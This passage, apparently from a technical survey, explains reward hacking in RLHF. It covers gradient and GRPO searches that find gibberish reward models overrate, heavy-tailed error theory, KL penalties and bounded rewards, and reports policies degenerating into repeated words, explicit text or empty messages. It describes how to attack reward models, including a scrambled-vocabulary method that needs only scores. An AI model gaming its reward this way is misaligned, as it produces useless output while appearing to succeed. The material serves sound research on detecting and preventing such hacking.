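The fourth step is necessary because the gradient ranks the swaps only approximately (*Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, 2024). HotFlip, an earlier method, tried only the top-ranked swap in each round, which *GlitchMiner* (2024) identifies as a source of inaccuracy. GCG still changes one token at a time, so it can miss strings that score well only after several simultaneous changes. It also keeps the number of tokens fixed.

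Christian and colleagues ran the search on GRM-Gemma2-2B. For "the greatest thing ever", the best strings of two or three tokens combined "LIFE" or "LOVE" with asterisks and scored up to 9.45, almost 5 points above the best single token. The asterisks probably come from Markdown, in which two asterisks on each side of a word make it bold. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists bold markers and exclamation marks among the surface features that can bias reward models.

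For longer responses, the researchers dropped the request for one word and asked "What is the best thing ever?" A search that started from a row of x's found a string scoring 9.68, which ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend !" When the question was about the worst thing ever, a string that included the words "This famous response WINS !" scored 7.52. Many high-scoring strings contained emoji, and many were ungrammatical. Searches for the lowest score ended in runs of code fragments, with scores as low as −16.97 for the best-thing question. One of these searches started from a list of the highest-scoring single words and replaced them all.

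The search does not penalise broken grammar, so ungrammatical results are expected. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026), which uses a similar search to make sentences harder to translate, notes that such optimisation tends to produce nonsense and starts from real text to keep the results closer to fluent. Starting from fluent text helped only partly here. The search began with a grammatical sentence about there being no objectively best thing and reached a score of 9.34 with a string that included the readable phrase "no universal best thing ever" but ended "ENJOY dearly bespoke bliss". The high-scoring strings are less alien than random tokens because they consist largely of warm or confident words, though in a jumbled order. This suggests that the reward model responds more to the presence of such words than to whether they form a sentence.

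Christian and colleagues did not compare these strings with a well-written answer to the same question, so they did not show that the reward model would prefer the broken version. They also ran few searches, and all the reported ones used a single model of 2 billion parameters. The exhaustive scoring covers only questions that a single word can answer. The follow-up raised the number of prompts to 54, but all of them are slight rewordings of a question about the best or worst thing. A code fragment that scores −11 as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is might score much higher after a programming question, or as the fortieth token of a long response.

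## Random token strings and the protection a KL penalty gives

High-scoring gibberish matters less if the KL penalty for writing it outweighs the reward. Lambert calls this penalty the main way to limit over-optimisation in practice. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that whether the penalty fails depends largely on how quickly reward errors become rarer as they get larger. They then tested two reward models on random strings and on strings found by search.

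### Heavy and light tails

Kwa and colleagues write the score of a response as U = V + X, where V is its true quality and X is the reward model's error. Over many responses from the reference policy, each quantity has a distribution. Its upper tail is the probability P(X > t) that a value exceeds some large number t. The tail is heavy if this probability falls more slowly than every exponential:

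e^(st) · P(X > t) → ∞ as t → ∞, for every s > 0

A tail that is not heavy is light. The normal distribution has a light tail. About one value in 740 lies more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, but only about one in 10²³ lies more than 10 standard deviations above it. If instead P(X > t) = t⁻³, the tail is heavy, with one value in a thousand exceeding 10 and one in a million exceeding 100.

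Strictly speaking, no reward model's scores are heavy-tailed, because a model with a limited context can read only finitely many strings, so its scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as heavy-tailed in effect if its values get large enough and follow a heavy-tailed curve over the range they cover.

### Unlimited reward at almost no cost

Their first main theorem applies when the score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. No matter how high the target reward or how small the allowed KL divergence, some policy exceeds the target while staying within that divergence.

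The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a threshold t and raise the total probability of all responses scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. Multiply the probabilities of these responses by the same factor, and shrink all the others slightly to compensate. The favoured responses score more than t and appear with probability c/t, so they add at least about c to the average reward. The KL cost is approximately

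(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(U > t) )

As t grows, the favoured responses become rarer under the reference policy, so producing each one adds more to the KL divergence, but the new policy also has to produce them less often. With a heavy tail, the second effect is larger, so the total divergence falls. The table shows the KL divergence for c = 10 in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Tail of the score | Cost at t = 1,000 | Cost at t = 1,000,000 |
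|---|---|---|
| Power law, t⁻³ | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| Exponential, e⁻ᵗ | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |

This construction does not involve quality. If quality has a light tail, a small KL divergence can change average quality only a little, so a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward while its answers stay about as good as the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

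The result carries over to language models because appending a token has only one possible outcome and the score depends only on the finished text. Any distribution over whole responses then corresponds to some policy that picks one token at a time. But the theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and they think reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together.

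### When the error has a light tail

The other main theorem is more reassuring. If the error has a light tail and is independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average quality rises without limit as the KL penalty's coefficient β goes to zero.

The formula for the optimal policy suggests why. It multiplies the probability of each response by exp(U/β), which splits into two factors:

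exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β)

If V and X are independent, the second factor gives more weight to responses with large errors but does not change the distribution of quality. The first factor gives more weight to good responses, exactly as it would if the reward model made no errors. This argument requires tails that fall faster than every exponential, as the normal distribution's do. Otherwise, the average of exp(U/β) becomes infinite for small β. Kwa and colleagues' published proof is weaker because they assume without proof in the last step that average quality diverges.

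Light tails also limit what a policy can gain from a fixed amount of KL divergence. If scores under the reference policy are normal with standard deviation σ, a divergence of K nats can raise the average score by at most σ√(2K). For 10 nats, the limit is about 4.5 standard deviations.

The most doubtful assumption is that error is independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues say this seems not to hold in practice, which they use to explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality decline even though reward models appear to have light tails. Weaker versions of the assumption are not enough. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The error is zero for very good and very bad responses, and normal with a standard deviation of 2 for middling ones. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go mostly to middling responses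 with large positive errors. As the score threshold for keeping responses rises, the average quality of those kept falls back to zero.

The assumption that error is independent of quality is plainly wrong for gibberish. A string of random tokens has about the lowest quality possible, so any high score it gets is almost entirely error. The assumption that quality has no upper limit is also odd for many tasks, such as answering a factual question.

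A simulation by Kwa and colleagues shows that the tail of the error distribution matters even when error is independent of quality. They drew quality and error separately, with quality varying twice as much as error in most cases, and kept the sample with the highest total out of n, for n up to 65,536. With normal errors, the quality of the chosen sample kept rising with n. With heavy-tailed errors, it usually rose at first, then started to fall after a hundred to a thousand samples. With the heaviest tail, a Lévy distribution, selection never noticeably improved quality.

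### Measurements from 2024

Kwa and colleagues gathered some early evidence on whether real reward models have heavy tails. They tested two open models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. Both are old and small by current standards.

Kwa and colleagues first scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 uniformly random tokens. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal. Starling's were ambiguous because the distribution leaned slightly to the right, its upper end was heavier than a normal distribution's, and one outlier could have indicated a heavy tail. They also applied the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of the ratios between the largest values and a cut-off. If the tail follows a power law, the estimate should settle as the cut-off changes. The estimate for Starling was about 0.20 at high cut-offs and fluctuated at lower ones. A steady 0.20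 would usually be read as a heavy tail that falls as t⁻⁵, but they judged the unsteady result consistent with a light tail.

Random strings don't represent a policy's output well, so Kwa and colleagues also had Llama 2 7B-chat write 16,000 strings of up to 133 tokens, each beginning with five random tokens. Starling's scores for these strings were approximately normal, with no sign of a heavy tail.

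This is modest evidence. A sample of 16,000 is too small to show much about strings that appear once in a billion responses, and a policy can learn to write those. Pooling all the scores may also hide differences between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the tail separately for each prompt and chooses among candidate responses more cautiously when the tail is heavy. However, it rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1, so a heavy tail there means that many candidates score near the top. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) broadly agrees with the 2024 finding for ordinary text, reporting that widely used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts.

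### The price of one string

Because sampling gives so little information about extreme scores, Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring strings, using a faster variant of greedy coordinate gradient. After 1,000 rounds of search, the best string for Starling scored 2.2377. Llama 2 7B-chat would almost never write this string, which had a log-probability of −1339.70. If the string filled all 133 tokens the search could change, each token had a typical probability of about one in 24,000, not much higher than the chance of picking it at random from the vocabulary.

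Suppose that a policy writes this string in a fraction α of its responses and otherwise behaves like the chat model. If q is the string's original probability, the KL cost is approximately

α · (log α − log q)

For α = 0.01, this gives 0.01 × (−4.61 + 1339.70) = 13.35 nats. The average reward rises by only about 0.026.

Both results are right, but the formulas printed in the paper contain sign errors. The paper gives the cost as α(log α − 1339.70), which would be negative, and the gain as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), which is 0.019. The stated gain of 0.0257 fits if the chat model's average reward was −0.3329, which makes the difference 2.5706.

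With β = 0.1, writing the string 1% of the time would add 0.026 points of reward but incur a KL penalty of 1.3. The string would have to outscore ordinary output by more than 133 points for the gain to exceed the penalty. The policy could raise its score far more with the same 13.35 nats of KL divergence by restricting itself to the best one in 630,000 of its ordinary responses. If scores are normal, these average nearly five standard deviations above the mean.

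A KL penalty strongly discourages gibberish without testing for it, because the reference policy almost never writes such strings. For this string, the protection would disappear only at a β below about 0.002. That threshold depends on the scale of the reward, since multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

The calculation also covers only one exact string. If a reward model overrated a whole family of similar strings, q would be the probability of the entire family, which could be much larger. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stronger search might also find a string with a higher score.

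### Training with and without the penalty

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early OpenAI experiment that trained GPT-2 to continue passages from novels. The reward was for positive sentiment, as scored by a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. Without a KL penalty, the policy continued unrelated passages with the same gibberish, which ended "easily easily easily!" The classifier gave this output an average score of about +8, equivalent to a 99.97% probability that it was positive. Adding a bonus for variety changed the words but did not make them coherent. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced these strings without anyone searching for them.

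The same project produced an accidental test of the penalty. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward in a run that used human ratings of sentiment. Ziegler and colleagues write that this alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Their account is short, and the following reconstruction seems the most natural. Reversing the whole training objective would reward low-rated text and also reward the policy for moving away from natural language. A second reversal, of the penalty alone, restores the pull towards natural language:

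−E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy therefore wrote fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The instructions told annotators to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. The KL penalty kept the text fluent but did not affect whether it was good, because explicit text is common enough in a language model's training data that it incurs only a small penalty.

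### Where the protection fails

The KL penalty for a string depends on how probable the reference policy finds it, and repetitive text can be highly probable, which is also why BARTScore rewarded it. Suppose that a reference policy starts one in a thousand responses with a certain odd word and then gives each further copy a probability of 0.95. A response of 133 copies has a log probability of −13.7, against −1339.70 for the string that the search found. A policy that wrote the repeated word in every response would incur roughly the same KL penalty as one that wrote the searched string in 1% of responses.

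Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) observed this kind of switch in training in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Their policy played a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and also served as the reference policy. A sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1. The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty for each token, but once the policy found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty. A penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. They therefore capped the policy's total KL divergence over each 256-token conversation at a fixed value.

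With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then replied with empty messages too, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5, and the short turns left room for many more scored replies. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to further empty turns, so each one added almost nothing to the divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the policy switched to empty messages only part of the time. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations above those of the 20-nat policy in 89% of comparisons.

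Cohen and colleagues argue that predictive models tend not to rule out simple patterns. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a pattern that occurs about once in 22,000 conversations, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. If so, the reference policy overestimates how common this behavior is, and the KL penalty for it is too small. Lengthening the conversations without raising the KL limit left empty replies as frequent at 10 nats and made them more frequent at 20. A small average divergence per token therefore gives little protection in long responses.

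Very large rewards can also outweigh the penalty. Kwa and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on an ordinary reward plus an artificial, heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". The training software continually adjusted β to hold the KL divergence near a small target. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with too many copies of "the". By the end, its responses consisted largely of that word, and the reward had passed a billion. The bonus was deliberately extreme, and repeating "the" adds little KL penalty, so the run shows only that the failure can occur in training, not that it is likely.

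Zhang, Li and colleagues made a similar test with less extreme scores. They raised the size of each score to a power of up to 10 and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking but turns a 2 into 1,024. Under a KL penalty, the policy's rating from a second, stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. They compared this with a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large increases in probability. Its order-2 version is

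D₂(π ‖ π_ref) = log Σ π(y | x)² / π_ref(y | x), summed over all responses y

Kwa and colleagues calculated a KL divergence of 13.35 nats for a policy that writes the string 1% of the time. The Rényi divergence is about 1,330 nats, because writing the string so rarely barely reduces it. With the Rényi penalty, the second reward model's rating rose and then levelled off, but this was partly because the penalty was stricter. Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL divergence, and Zhang, Li and colleagues used a coefficient of 1 for both penalties, so a larger KL coefficient might also have prevented the collapse.

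They saw the same contrast with unaltered scores when they trained a policy to find gibberish that a recent reward model overrates. They again used an outside reward model as the judge, and it could have had its own blind spots.

### Bounded rewards

A more direct remedy is to cap the score any response can get. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, because a response that appears 1% of the time can then raise the average by at most 1% of the reward's range.

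Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested a bounded reward called Preference as Reward (PAR):

reward = σ(r − r_ref)

Here r_ref is the score of a response from the reference policy to the same prompt. The result is the Bradley-Terry formula's predicted probability that a person would prefer the new response. It lies between 0 and 1 and flattens out as r grows.

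In the toy reward model from the first section, the best real answer scored 4 and the gibberish 12. If the reference response scores 2, the bounded rewards are 0.88 and 0.99995. The gibberish still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 8 points to 0.12. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of gibberish against the real answer by e⁸⁰ under the original reward, but by only 3.3 under the bounded one. The KL penalty must still be large enough. With β = 0.005, the factor under the bounded reward is e²⁴, which more than offsets the 13.7 nats of the repeated word.

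Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 prompts, with a KL coefficient of 0.005. DeepSeek-V3 compared the resulting models with the starting model on the general instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for response length. The last column gives the average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, where the starting model scored 4.56.

| Reward | Win rate against starting model | MT-Bench |
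|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around a running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

A policy that loses almost every comparison with the model it started from is presumably writing nearly degenerate text. Clipping may have failed because the running mean rises with the scores, which raises the ceiling too. In a separate comparison, a fixed ceiling reduced the problem, as did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1.

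People agreed reasonably well with the automatic judges. Two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of responses from a PAR run on other data and preferred the trained policy in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5-nano.

PAR's benefit varied with the model and the algorithm. Without PAR, Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B also collapsed under PPO, but Qwen3-4B improved steadily with or without it. PAR helped less under GRPO. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the benefit comes from stabilising PPO's reward-predicting network, which is different from removing the incentive to produce gibberish. PAR also did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, so it mattered less when training stopped.

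Bounding the reward can also do harm where extreme outcomes are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a program that trades shares. If its reward is bounded above and below, it has no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

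## Gibberish that outscored GPT-5 answers

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* compared gibberish with good answers to the same prompts, which neither Christian and colleagues nor Kwa and colleagues did. Zhang and colleagues trained policies to produce meaningless strings for two leading reward models and scored GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts. One of the models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2, yet it scored the gibberish above GPT-5's answer at least 97.6% of the time.

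The paper first appeared in April 2026 as *Beyond Semantic Manipulation*. That version fed the policy's token IDs, the numbers for the entries in its vocabulary, directly to a reward model with a different vocabulary. A November 2026 revision added a second method and changed some of the figures.

### Scrambling the vocabulary

Because a fluent policy almost never draws gibberish, Zhang and colleagues placed a fixed substitution between the policy and the reward model. If s is the rule that replaces each token with another, the policy writes y but earns the score of the scrambled version:

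reward = r(x, s(y)), where s(y) = s(y₁), s(y₂), s(y₃), …

Suppose s turns "the" into "LoginPage", "dog" into "jetzt" and "ran" into "ntohs". When the policy writes "the dog ran", the reward model receives "LoginPage jetzt ntohs". The rule stays the same throughout training, so "the" always becomes "LoginPage". The policy receives the score for the scrambled text but never the text itself.

The revised paper uses two such rules. In the first, the policy and the reward model share a vocabulary, which the researchers shuffle once at random, leaving the designated special tokens in place. The second, which comes from the original version of the paper, passes the policy's token IDs to a reward model with a different vocabulary without converting them to text. This scrambles the response because the same ID stands for different text in each vocabulary. Token 5,000, for example, is one piece of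 text in Qwen3's vocabulary and a different piece in Llama's.

Shuffling changes which strings the reward model is likely to receive at the start of training, but not which strings are possible. Each token has exactly one counterpart, so the policy could still send the reward model a perfect English answer by writing the right gibberish. The policy's ordinary writing now reaches the reward model as non-language, and the policy explores from there during training. This scrambled text keeps some statistical features of language, since a few tokens recur constantly and most are rare.

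The rest of the training was fairly standard. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO with eight responses per prompt, a 2,048-token limit per response and an ordinary learning rate. They set β to 0, which removes the KL penalty.

### How one lucky string dominates an update

GRPO's way of comparing responses suits this kind of search. Suppose that seven of the eight responses to a prompt score −18 and the eighth scores +20. The mean is −13.25 and the standard deviation is 12.57. GRPO gives each response an advantage, which is its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

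(−18 + 13.25) / 12.57 = −0.38

(20 + 13.25) / 12.57 = +2.65

The eight advantages add up to zero, so the lucky string's advantage equals the sum of the other seven in magnitude. The update makes each of the string's tokens more likely in that context, whether or not the token contributed to the high score.

The size of the lucky string's lead does not affect the advantages here. If the eighth response had scored −17, the standard deviation would have been 0.33, and the advantages would again have been −0.38 and +2.65. So even when all of a policy's outputs score terribly, GRPO will push it toward gibberish that scores slightly better than the rest as strongly as it would toward a much better string.

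### The scores

The second reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, ranked sixth on RewardBench 2. The table gives average scores for both. The percentages are attack success rates, which Zhang and colleagues define as the share of individual responses that score above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Response | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
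| Random tokens | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1.0%) |
| Policy trained with mismatched vocabularies | +33.64 (97.6%) | +16.86 (97.9%) |
| Policy trained with a shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 (100%) | +14.81 (92.9%) |

On the Llama-based model, the smaller of the two average leads over GPT-5's answers was 16 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of that size implies about a one in ten million chance that a person would prefer GPT-5's answer.

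One prompt was a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. GPT-5's story scored +14.38 on the Qwen-based reward model. A string from the policy with the shuffled vocabulary scored +15.56. The string contains no sentences and repeats the German word for "now", the name of a Chinese city, the Chinese word for "tasty", "LoginPage" and the networking function name "ntohs".

The gibberish seems to earn a similar score whatever the prompt, like BLEURT's hotel review. On the Qwen-based model, the lowest-scoring of the eight scrambled responses to each prompt averaged +14.04 and the highest-scoring averaged +15.49, a narrow range. With the shuffled vocabulary, 57 of 800 responses failed to outscore GPT-5's answers. At least 48 of the 57 came from six prompts on which all eight responses fell short, probably because GPT-5's answers to those prompts scored unusually high.

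GPT-5's answers are a reasonable standard of quality, but they are not the highest-scoring readable text. Nobody had trained GPT-5 to score well on these two reward models, and a policy trained on either of them in the usual way would probably learn readable tricks that score above +17 or +8. The results therefore show that gibberish can beat good answers, but not that it can beat every readable answer.

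### Why novelty is not enough

Nearly all of the random strings scored far below GPT-5's answers, although each string was 2,048 tokens drawn uniformly from the policy's vocabulary and so about as unfamiliar as text can be. This rules out the simplest explanation, that reward models give high scores to anything unfamiliar. Most junk in the single-token results also scored low.

Random sampling could not feasibly have found strings that score as high as those the search found. On the Llama-based model, the lowest and highest of eight random strings averaged −4.16 and −2.33. If the scores are roughly normal, that range implies a standard deviation of about 0.64, so the mismatched-vocabulary strings' +33.64 is nearly 60 standard deviations above the random mean.

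Strings like these could exist in enormous numbers even without the heavy tails that Kwa and colleagues looked for. If scores followed a normal distribution even at the extremes, about one random string in 10⁷²⁰ would score that high. Llama's vocabulary allows roughly 10¹⁰⁴⁶⁰ strings of 2,048 tokens, so more than 10⁹⁷⁰⁰ would qualify. A real network's scores may not follow a normal distribution that far out, so the calculation is only an illustration. It suggests that the existence of high-scoring gibberish is unsurprising, and that the more important finding is how easily training found it.

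During training, the average reward started at −18.15, rose slowly for about 500 steps, then climbed quickly and passed GPT-5's average within 1,500 steps. With 64 prompts in a batch and eight responses to each, 1,500 steps amount to 768,000 scored responses. That is tiny next to 10⁷²⁰, so the scores of intermediate strings must have guided the policy most of the way.

At the start, scrambled prose scored about 15 points below uniformly random tokens, even though both are meaningless. The difference may come from the repeated tokens in scrambled prose, or from its length, since the random strings always filled all 2,048 tokens. Either way, the reward model scores some kinds of gibberish much lower than others, and GRPO can learn from those differences.

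### A stronger search than coordinate search

Kwa and colleagues' best string scored 2.57 points above the chat model's average output, which gives it a predicted 93% chance of being preferred. The best average in the table is 26 points above GPT-5's.

Several differences could explain the gap. Coordinate search improves one string at a time by swapping tokens, and Kwa and colleagues considered only three replacement tokens for each of 133 positions per round. GRPO trains a policy that can change many tokens at once and reuse useful patterns across prompts. The strings in Zhang and colleagues' experiments were also about 15 times longer, which leaves more room to raise the score. But the two groups attacked different reward models, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from the search method.

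GRPO also has the practical advantage of needing only the reward model's scores, whereas coordinate search needs its gradients. Anyone who can submit token IDs to a reward model and see its scores could run the GRPO search without access to the model's weights.

### The last 256 tokens

Zhang and colleagues also truncated finished strings at 256-token intervals and scored each shortened version. Both reward models gave low or negative scores below 1,024 tokens. The Llama-based model's score rose from about +7 at 1,792 tokens to more than +30 at the full 2,048.

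They take this as a sign that the reward models' scoring fails at particular lengths. The jump could also reflect how the policy learned. If most responses ran to the limit during training, the policy received a score only for the full string and was not trained to make its first 1,792 tokens score well on their own.

Cutting a string at 1,792 tokens changes both its length and its ending, so the experiment also cannot separate their effects. The ending could matter a great deal, since many reward models compute the score at the last token. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found a similar effect in gibberish prompts produced by coordinate search. They removed one token at a time and measured the change in the language model's predictions as a KL divergence. In one example of 19 words and a full stop, removing the full stop changed the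 predictions by 16.23, while removing the next most influential token changed them by 2.75. Predictions for ordinary sentences also depended heavily on the final punctuation. Deleting 256 tokens from the middle of the reward-model strings, instead of the end, would help distinguish the effect of length from that of the ending.

If the strings do run to the limit without an end-of-response token, they would get no credit under a common precaution that Lambert recommends, which is to score only finished responses and penalize the rest. A policy might then learn to end the string just before the limit, but it is unknown whether the string would still score as high.

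### Tokens the model hardly ever saw

The contents of the strings may partly explain their high scores. Against the Llama-based reward model, the strings from mismatched vocabularies were mostly reserved special tokens, along with short broken fragments of text. Meta left the reserved tokens in the vocabulary as placeholders for later use, so they do not appear in ordinary text.

Some other vocabulary entries are nearly as rare in training. Developers usually build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. A username or piece of code that was common in the first collection gets its own token but may hardly appear in the second. Land and Bartolo (2024) call these under-trained tokens in *Fishing for Magikarp*. The title refers to "SolidGoldMagikarp", a well-known example that made earlier models behave strangely. They tested 2,540 suspicious tokens in Llama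 3 8B and confirmed 556 as under-trained.

An under-trained token is a real counterpart of the rare feature in the first section's toy reward model. The network takes each token as a vector of numbers, which training adjusts only when the token occurs. If a token occurs in neither the language model's training text nor the human comparisons, its vector carries almost no information about how people would judge it. As in the toy model, the token could raise or lower the score, but a search would keep the tokens that happen to raise it.

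The token "итися", a Ukrainian verb ending, supports this account. Land and Bartolo list it among the under-trained tokens of Llama 3 70B, and it also appears in a string that Zhang and colleagues print. The strings that fooled the Qwen-based reward model are full of foreign words and code names, which are also common types of under-trained token. *From Where Words Come* (2026) analysed under-trained tokens in three models for writing code. Most of those in the Qwen and Gemma models were words or characters in non-Latin scripts, and 44% of those in StarCoder2 were variable names or parts of them.

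But a match in type is weak evidence, because a foreign word or a name from code can be well trained. "assertNotNull", which appears in one of the strings, is a standard command in software tests and must be common in any large collection of code. A similar command, ".assertFalse", was the lowest-scoring answer to the question about the greatest thing ever in one of the models that Christian and colleagues tested. That was a different reward model and a one-token response, but it suggests that the same kind of token can raise or lower a score depending on where it appears.

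The reserved tokens are partly a side effect of the method. Qwen3's vocabulary has about 152,000 entries and Llama's has about 128,000, so Zhang and colleagues replaced every ID beyond Llama's range with Llama's last ID, which is a reserved token. About 24,000 of Qwen3's tokens therefore become the same reserved token, which makes it very easy for the policy to produce.

The random strings came from Qwen's vocabulary too, so roughly 300 of the 2,048 tokens in each should have been copies of that reserved token, yet they averaged −3.42. Scattered copies are evidently not enough, and the arrangement or density of the tokens must also matter. The shuffled-vocabulary result likewise suggests that something besides the reserved tokens raises scores. Those strings scored highest of all, at +43.78, but the policy could not have relied on the reserved tokens if they were among the special tokens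 that the shuffle left in place, because a Llama model almost never writes special tokens.

Research on other kinds of model gives some indirect support. Melamed and colleagues found that gibberish prompts contain more tokens that are rare in the training data than ordinary prompts do. They suggest that under-trained tokens may give the search a stronger signal. However, their prompts had an unusually varied vocabulary, whereas the reward-model strings repeat a narrow set of tokens. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) studied 40 text-embedding models, which turn passages into vectors so that software can compare their meanings. It found 868 tokens that distort the measured similarity of sentences. These often included unused and special tokens, for reasons that remain unexplained.

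In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) cite reports that newer models, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, still have such tokens. They also asked models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed at least one of the three tasks on 22,026 tokens, or 17.17% of its vocabulary. That is about 40 times Land and Bartolo's count for Llama 3 8B, mainly because the test is much broader and also counts well-trained tokens whose letters the model miscounts.

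No one has yet tested whether under-trained tokens cause the high scores. One experiment would be to bar the policy from using them and measure how high it could still score. Another would be to apply Tang and colleagues' repair, which replaces a problem token with several smaller ones that spell the same text. The repair fixed 85.1% of the failing tokens across ten language models without changing the models. If making the same replacement in a reward model's input sharply lowered the gibberish's score but not the scores of good answers, under-trained tokens would explain much of the effect. If the gibberish's score hardly changed, the cause would have to be the pattern of tokens.

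### Whether ordinary training would get there

Zhang and colleagues deliberately scrambled the vocabulary and used no KL penalty. Ordinary RLHF does not scramble the vocabulary and usually has a KL penalty, so their experiment gives strong evidence that high-scoring gibberish exists but much weaker evidence that a normal policy would find it.

The penalty for a long string of rare tokens can be very large. The string that Kwa and colleagues found cost about 10 nats per token. At the same price, a string of 2,048 tokens would have a log probability of −20,480 under the reference policy. A policy that wrote it in 1% of its responses would incur a KL divergence of

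0.01 × (20,480 − 4.6) ≈ 205 nats

If its other responses scored as well as GPT-5's, its average reward would rise by

0.01 × (43.78 − 17.48) ≈ 0.26

With β = 0.1, the penalty is 20.5 points, nearly 80 times the gain. This string gains about 10 times as much reward as the one from coordinate search, but its KL divergence is about 15 times as large. The comparison is rough because the two reward models use different scales, but a much higher score does not by itself make a string more worthwhile for a policy trained with a KL penalty.

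Ten nats per token is probably too high an estimate for these strings, though, because repetition makes the later tokens much easier to predict. Suppose the first 200 tokens contribute 10 nats each and the other 1,848 contribute only 0.1 each. Writing the string 1% of the time would then add about 22 nats to the KL divergence instead of 205. With β = 0.005, the coefficient that Fu and colleagues used, the penalty would be 0.11 points, less than the 0.26 gain. These per-token figures are invented, and the real ones would depend on the string and the reference policy. Scoring the published strings with an ordinary language model would settle the question and take little compute.

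Even without a penalty, the policy would have to move from fluent answers to high-scoring gibberish. In these experiments, it started at −18.15, where almost any change was an improvement. A policy that already writes good answers starts at around +17 on the same reward model, and the gibberish it might first produce probably scores far lower, as both random tokens and scrambled prose do. GRPO would therefore tend to push the policy back toward good answers before it reached the high-scoring strings. The policy could still reach them if some stray tokens raised the score of an otherwise good answer. Ziegler and colleagues' GPT-2 policy degenerated in this way without any scrambling, presumably because each extra positive word raised the sentiment classifier's score. Whether this could happen with a modern reward model depends on how it scores half-degenerate text, which the policy in these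 experiments never had to produce.

The score can also depend on how the training system passes responses to the reward model. If both models share a vocabulary, the system can pass token IDs directly, and the reward model receives exactly what the policy wrote. If the system converts the response to text and then back to tokens, neighbouring fragments may merge into different tokens. Software can also be set to read a special token's name as ordinary characters, which would remove the reserved tokens. A string that depends on an exact sequence of IDs could lose much of its score in the conversion, whereas a single repeated word would usually stay the same.

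## Finding a reward model's failures and retraining it on them

One way to repair a reward model that overrates gibberish is to add the gibberish to its training data as rejected responses. Zhang and colleagues suggest this for the strings they found but leave it to future work. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, had already tried this on failures that are mostly readable. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to find responses that a reward model overrates, then retrains the reward model to score those responses lower.

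### Searching where two reward models disagree

The search needs some sign that a response is bad, and people are too slow to judge every response during training. Bukharin and colleagues therefore use a second reward model. The policy earns most when the target reward model R₁ scores a response highly and the second model R₂ scores it low:

reward = R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

reward = R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

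The threshold T(x) is the target's average score for the starting model's responses to the same prompt. Bukharin and colleagues rescale both models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and set λ between 8 and 12. They list C as −25, but only a positive value fits the formula.

The invented scores below show what each part of the formula prevents, with λ = 10, T = 0 and C = 25.

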